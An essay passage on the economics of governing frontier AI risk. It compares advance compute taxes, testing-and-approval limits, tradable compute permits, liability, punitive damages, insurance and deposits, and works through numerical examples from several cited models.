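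Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that both kinds of tax fail and that mandatory testing followed by approval gives the best result. In this example, though, the advance tax does much better than the other tax, achieving 96% of the possible gain even though it leads to a test of the wrong size. If a test on 10,000 people were certain to reveal the truth, the regulator and the developer would choose the same test and the advance tax would work perfectly. The case against advance taxes is therefore strongest when people can only learn about a danger by exposing many users to it.

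(A tax can also copy the limit exactly. Guerreiro and colleagues describe one that takes all the developer's revenue unless it chooses the right number of users. That is a limit in everything but name.)

Testing and approval also has weaknesses. Guerreiro and colleagues measure success by the regulator's beliefs and assume that developers are never more pessimistic than the regulator. If the regulator is wrong, the limit enforces the regulator's mistake. In their model, testing has value only if a release can be undone. Otherwise, the regulator can only allow or forbid each system.

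Limited release is at least practical. Britain's financial regulator introduced sandboxes for new products in 2015, and more than 50 regulators have since adopted them. Guerreiro and colleagues also cite Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to restrict the release of its Claude Mythos model while it learned about the risks. But a limit on users, like a tax on sales, doesn't prevent harm that occurs before release, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

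*Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) finds that taxes set in advance can achieve the best result. In its model, two technologies compete for users and scientists, and either might turn out to be harmful. The government charges each industry a tax equal to the harm it expects from the technology that industry uses, given the evidence so far. The tax leads industries to choose the right technology. It also leads scientists to work on the right one, under a further assumption about how research effort produces progress.

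The two results are compatible. Everyone in Gans's model has the same beliefs, so the government doesn't have to correct for a developer's optimism. His tax also varies between industries and changes with the evidence about each technology. A flat charge per FLOP does neither, so his result only weakly supports such a charge. Because developers pay it in advance, the charge avoids the worst problem in Guerreiro and colleagues' model, which is that optimists ignore payments they never expect to owe. But a developer would owe as much for a system that had passed its tests as for one trained with the same compute that had failed them.

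Gans also considers a government that can act only against technologies already known to be harmful. Suppose each advance in a technology adds $100 million to its value, and using it does $150 million of harm. It isn't worth using after one advance, but it is after two. A tax of $150 million would still allow its use after the second advance, but a ban wouldn't. Scientists may be right to work harder on the harmful technology until its value exceeds its harm.

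In these conditions Gans ranks liability for harm after it happens highest, followed by a tax, a ban on use, and a ban on research. Liability ranks above a tax because a technology with no record of harm isn't taxed, but its users still expect to pay if it proves harmful. This again depends on shared beliefs, since liability won't deter users who are sure that the technology is safe either. Gans adds that the case for bans is stronger when the harm exceeds the value of even the improved technology, as many people think it would in an AI catastrophe.

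Koh and Sanguanmoo (2025), whose work Guerreiro and colleagues discuss, study a regulator who doesn't know what a developer will learn during development. They find that the policy with the best guaranteed result is to leave further development untaxed up to a hard limit, which the regulator can move over time. Suppose a developer would gain $30 million by continuing after good news and lose $10 million by continuing after bad news. Without a tax, it continues only if the news is good. A tax of $40 million would make it stop either way, so what it learned would not affect its decision. A regulator who knew these figures could keep the tax below $30 million, but the regulator in the study doesn't know them.

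This reasoning holds only if the developer bears enough of the harm that bad news would deter it. If so, the policy for compute would be no tax up to some amount of training and a ban above it, rather than a flat charge per FLOP.

### Does dearer compute make a race safer?

Developers also compete, and a tax may affect how much they spend on safety. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model a race in which each developer buys compute and divides it between performance and safety. Better performance raises a developer's chance of winning, but everyone loses if any developer causes a disaster.

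Let X_p be the compute that a developer spends on performance and X_s what it spends on safety. Its performance p and its safety s are

p = B × X_p^β and s = A × X_s^α / p^θ

where s is the odds against that developer causing a disaster, so s = 9 means a 90% chance that it doesn't. A and B measure how productive the developer is. The exponents α and β say how fast safety and performance improve with more compute, and θ says how much harder a system becomes to make safe as its performance rises. When developers are identical, Jensen and colleagues find that dearer compute makes a disaster less likely if and only if θ is greater than α/β.

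Suppose α and β are both 0.5, two developers each have a 90% chance of avoiding a disaster, and a tax leads them to halve both kinds of spending. The chance that neither causes a disaster starts at 81%. If θ is 2, it rises to 86%, because less powerful systems are much easier to make safe. If θ is 0.5, it falls to 78%, because the cut in safety spending matters more. (Developers might also change how they divide their compute. Jensen and colleagues allow for this and find the same condition.)

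There is little evidence on which case is closer to the truth. Jensen and colleagues mention one study in which helpful and harmless language models improved at similar rates as they grew, and present it as an example where cheaper compute might be safer. But that study measured how well chatbots behave, not how hard it is to prevent a catastrophe with far more capable systems.

A government could avoid the problem by taxing only the compute that developers use for performance. In the example with θ at 0.5, halving only that compute would raise the chance of avoiding a disaster from 81% to 84%. But the tax would give developers a reason to call everything safety work, and the same computation often does serve both safety and performance.

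In this model, a large enough subsidy to one developer makes a disaster very unlikely, because its rivals can't keep up and it can be careful without falling behind. A smaller subsidy may make a disaster more likely by intensifying the race. Helping the more cautious developer can also increase the risk if its rival responds by taking fewer precautions. Exempting one company from a tax would need care for the same reasons.

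Jensen and colleagues checked these results by computer for many sets of numbers but did not prove them. Their model also assumes that developers can't join or leave the race, so it is no guide to a tax high enough to make companies give up. A large training tax would probably have most of its effect that way.

Countries can race as well. Guerreiro and colleagues cite work by Lian and Schaab (2026) on how competition between countries changes each government's incentive to regulate AI. Suppose each of two countries has a developer that would gain $60 billion from a training run, and each run does $100 billion of expected harm, half of it in each country. A worldwide tax would be $100 billion per run, and neither developer would train. If each government counted only the harm at home, it would charge $50 billion, both developers would train, and each country would end up $40 billion worse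 off. If a government also thought that falling behind its rival would cost the country $70 billion, it would pay its developer $20 billion to train.

### Tradable permits

A government could cap compute and let developers trade permits to use it. In the World Economic Forum article *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Christoph proposes a limit on the total compute used for high-stakes training runs in each period. Independent evaluators would give each developer a risk multiplier, so a developer with weak safeguards would need more permits for the same run. Random audits and rising penalties would enforce the system, and money from permit auctions could pay for auditors in countries that lack them.

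Suppose permits cost $1 per 10^18 FLOP and two developers each plan a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If one has a multiplier of 0.5 and the other a multiplier of 2, the first pays $250 million and the second pays $1 billion. The second developer could save up to $750 million by improving its safeguards. This answers the objection that a flat charge makes a careful developer pay as much as a reckless one.

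With the multiplier, though, the cap no longer fixes the amount of compute. If every developer earned a multiplier of 0.5, permits for 10^27 FLOP would cover runs totalling 2 × 10^27. The evaluators would also have to judge a model before it is trained, relying on the developer's plans and earlier models. They need to estimate only how many times as dangerous one run is as another, but even that is difficult. A tax could use the same multipliers, so they are not a reason to prefer permits.

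Christoph accepts that permits would share some weaknesses of a compute tax, such as developers splitting up training runs, and that governments might use the monitoring to spy on private companies. He still thinks imperfect pricing is better than none, noting that emissions covered by the European carbon market have fallen by about 47%, after an early period in which regulators issued too many permits. But only a few firms would buy permits for the largest training runs, and the richest could keep its rivals out by buying more than it needs. Carbon markets mostly avoid this problem because thousands of firms buy permits.

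Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, also propose tradable allowances, but they want to cut the computation companies use to answer queries, both to reduce emissions and to help universities and small companies compete. They estimate that OpenAI alone uses roughly 10^27 FLOP a year for this, about twice the estimate for training Grok 4.

A scheme that rewards efficiency could make a catastrophe more likely. Bornstein and Bedi cite the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example of what scarcity can achieve. After US export controls restricted its access to advanced chips, it found ways to match leading models at a fraction of the cost. This is a success if the aim is to save electricity, but it also suggests that a tax or cap on compute would speed up the discoveries that make each FLOP more powerful, which would work against the aim of delaying dangerous abilities.

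### Making developers pay afterwards

A large advantage of liability over a tax or a cap is that the government doesn't have to estimate the harm in advance. It waits to see what happens, and the developer, who often knows more about its own system, decides which precautions are worthwhile. Guerreiro and colleagues say liability works well when developers know more than regulators and the two disagree little about the risk.

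But limited liability means that a company can't lose more than it has. Suppose a developer has $50 billion of assets and expects to gain $600 million from a training run. The table shows four possible dangers, each with an expected harm of $1 billion.

| Harm if the disaster happens | Chance | Expected harm | What the company expects to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 1 in 10 | $1 billion | $1 billion |
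| $100 billion | 1 in 100 | $1 billion | $500 million |
| $1 trillion | 1 in 1,000 | $1 billion | $50 million |
| $10 quadrillion | 1 in 10 million | $1 billion | $5,000 |

The company should cancel the run in every row, since $600 million is less than $1 billion. Liability leads it to cancel only in the first row. In the last row, where the harm is human extinction, even $5,000 is an overestimate, because nobody would be left to sue. An advance tax of $1 billion would stop the run in all four cases.

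Companies can also make the problem worse deliberately. In the third row, a subsidiary with only $1 billion of assets would expect to pay $1 million, so a large developer could gain by handing its riskiest runs to a small company it owns.

Guerreiro and colleagues analyse a case in which a developer can't pay more than its sales revenue. Taxes on actual harm then fail even if the developer and the regulator agree about the risk. Advance taxes still lead to the right decision about full release, but the developer tests on too many people. Their system of testing and approval still works because it doesn't depend on anyone's ability to pay.

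Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposed in 2024 that courts make companies pay for the risk of catastrophes too large for them to compensate afterwards. If an AI system did modest harm in a way that might easily have been catastrophic, the court would add punitive damages for that risk. He would also require developers of dangerous systems to carry liability insurance.

In the third row, the company can pay only $50 billion of a $1 trillion loss, which leaves $950 million of expected harm unpaid. Suppose the same flaw also has a 5% chance of causing a minor accident that does $100 million of damage. If the court adds $19 billion in punitive damages after such an accident, which the company can afford, the company's expected payment rises by 5% of that, or $950 million, the same amount as the unpaid expected harm.

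This is a clever solution, but it relies on smaller accidents happening before a catastrophe. If the chance of a minor accident were only 1%, the punitive damages would have to be $95 billion, more than the company has. If a catastrophe came without a minor accident first, there would be nothing to punish. A company facing a $19 billion penalty for a $100 million accident would also try very hard to hide it.

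The court would have to estimate the same unknown probability that makes a training tax hard to set, although it would have an accident to learn from. American courts might also not allow the award. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the ordinary damages would be constitutional, and this one would be 190 times. An optimistic developer would also expect few accidents and underestimate the penalty, as it would any payment due only after an accident.

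Insurance handles a developer's optimism better, because the insurer sets the premium from its own estimate of the risk. Full cover for the $1 trillion danger would cost at least $1 billion, the same as the right tax, and the insurer would have a reason to inspect the developer's safeguards. But insurers have limited assets too, and Guerreiro and colleagues cite a report that major insurers have been trying to exclude AI from their corporate policies. If the law required cover that nobody would sell, the requirement would amount to a ban.

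A deposit is a simpler way to ensure the money exists. Bornstein and Bedi mention that developers could pay one before deployment and get it back with interest if their model causes no safety problems for a set period. A deposit can't be larger than what the developer can raise, so it too falls far short of the cost of a catastrophe.

### A tax or a cap on total compute?

Weitzman's comparison of slopes implies that a government should tax compute if, as compute use grows, its marginal value to developers falls more steeply than its marginal harm rises, and cap it otherwise.

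Suppose that without any policy, developers would use 10^28 FLOP a year for training, or 100 units of 10^26 FLOP each. At $1 per 10^18 FLOP, each unit costs them $100 million. Suppose the q-th unit is worth 100 − q million dollars to them beyond its cost. Marginal value then falls by $1 million with each additional unit, and a tax of $10 million per unit reduces training by 10%. Suppose also that a catastrophe would cost $10 quadrillion and that its yearly probability rises with the square of the compute used.

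| Yearly chance of catastrophe at 100 units | Slope of marginal damage | Best number of units | Tax per unit at that level | Better instrument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | $0.2 million | 83 | $17 million | Tax |
| 1 in a million | $2 million | 33 | $67 million | Cap |
| 1 in 10,000 | $200 million | 0.5 | $99.5 million | Cap |

A tenfold change in the probability is enough to reverse the choice between a tax and a cap, and expert estimates of the danger from AI differ by far more than that. The choice depends just as much on how the risk rises with compute. If the risk were proportional to compute, marginal damage would be flat and a tax would always pass the test. But at a probability of one in a million, the right tax would be $100 million per unit, which is the choke price, so either a tax or a cap would end training.

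The slope of the developers' side is no better known, because there is no training tax anywhere and nobody has observed how developers respond to one. If a $10 million tax reduced training by 4% instead of 10%, the slope would be $2.5 million, and a tax would be better in the second row as well.

The case for a cap on AI compute is stronger than the slopes alone suggest, because a discovery that makes each FLOP more useful probably also makes it more dangerous. Under a fixed tax, developers would then use more compute just when it had become riskier, as with ozone on sunny days. Under a cap, they could still build more capable models with the compute they are allowed, so the government would have to keep tightening the cap.

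Training compute also accumulates faster than carbon. One year's carbon emissions add little to the stock in the air, but if training compute quadruples every year, the latest year accounts for three quarters of all the compute ever used. If a tax were too low for a single year, developers could do more training in that year than in all previous years combined.
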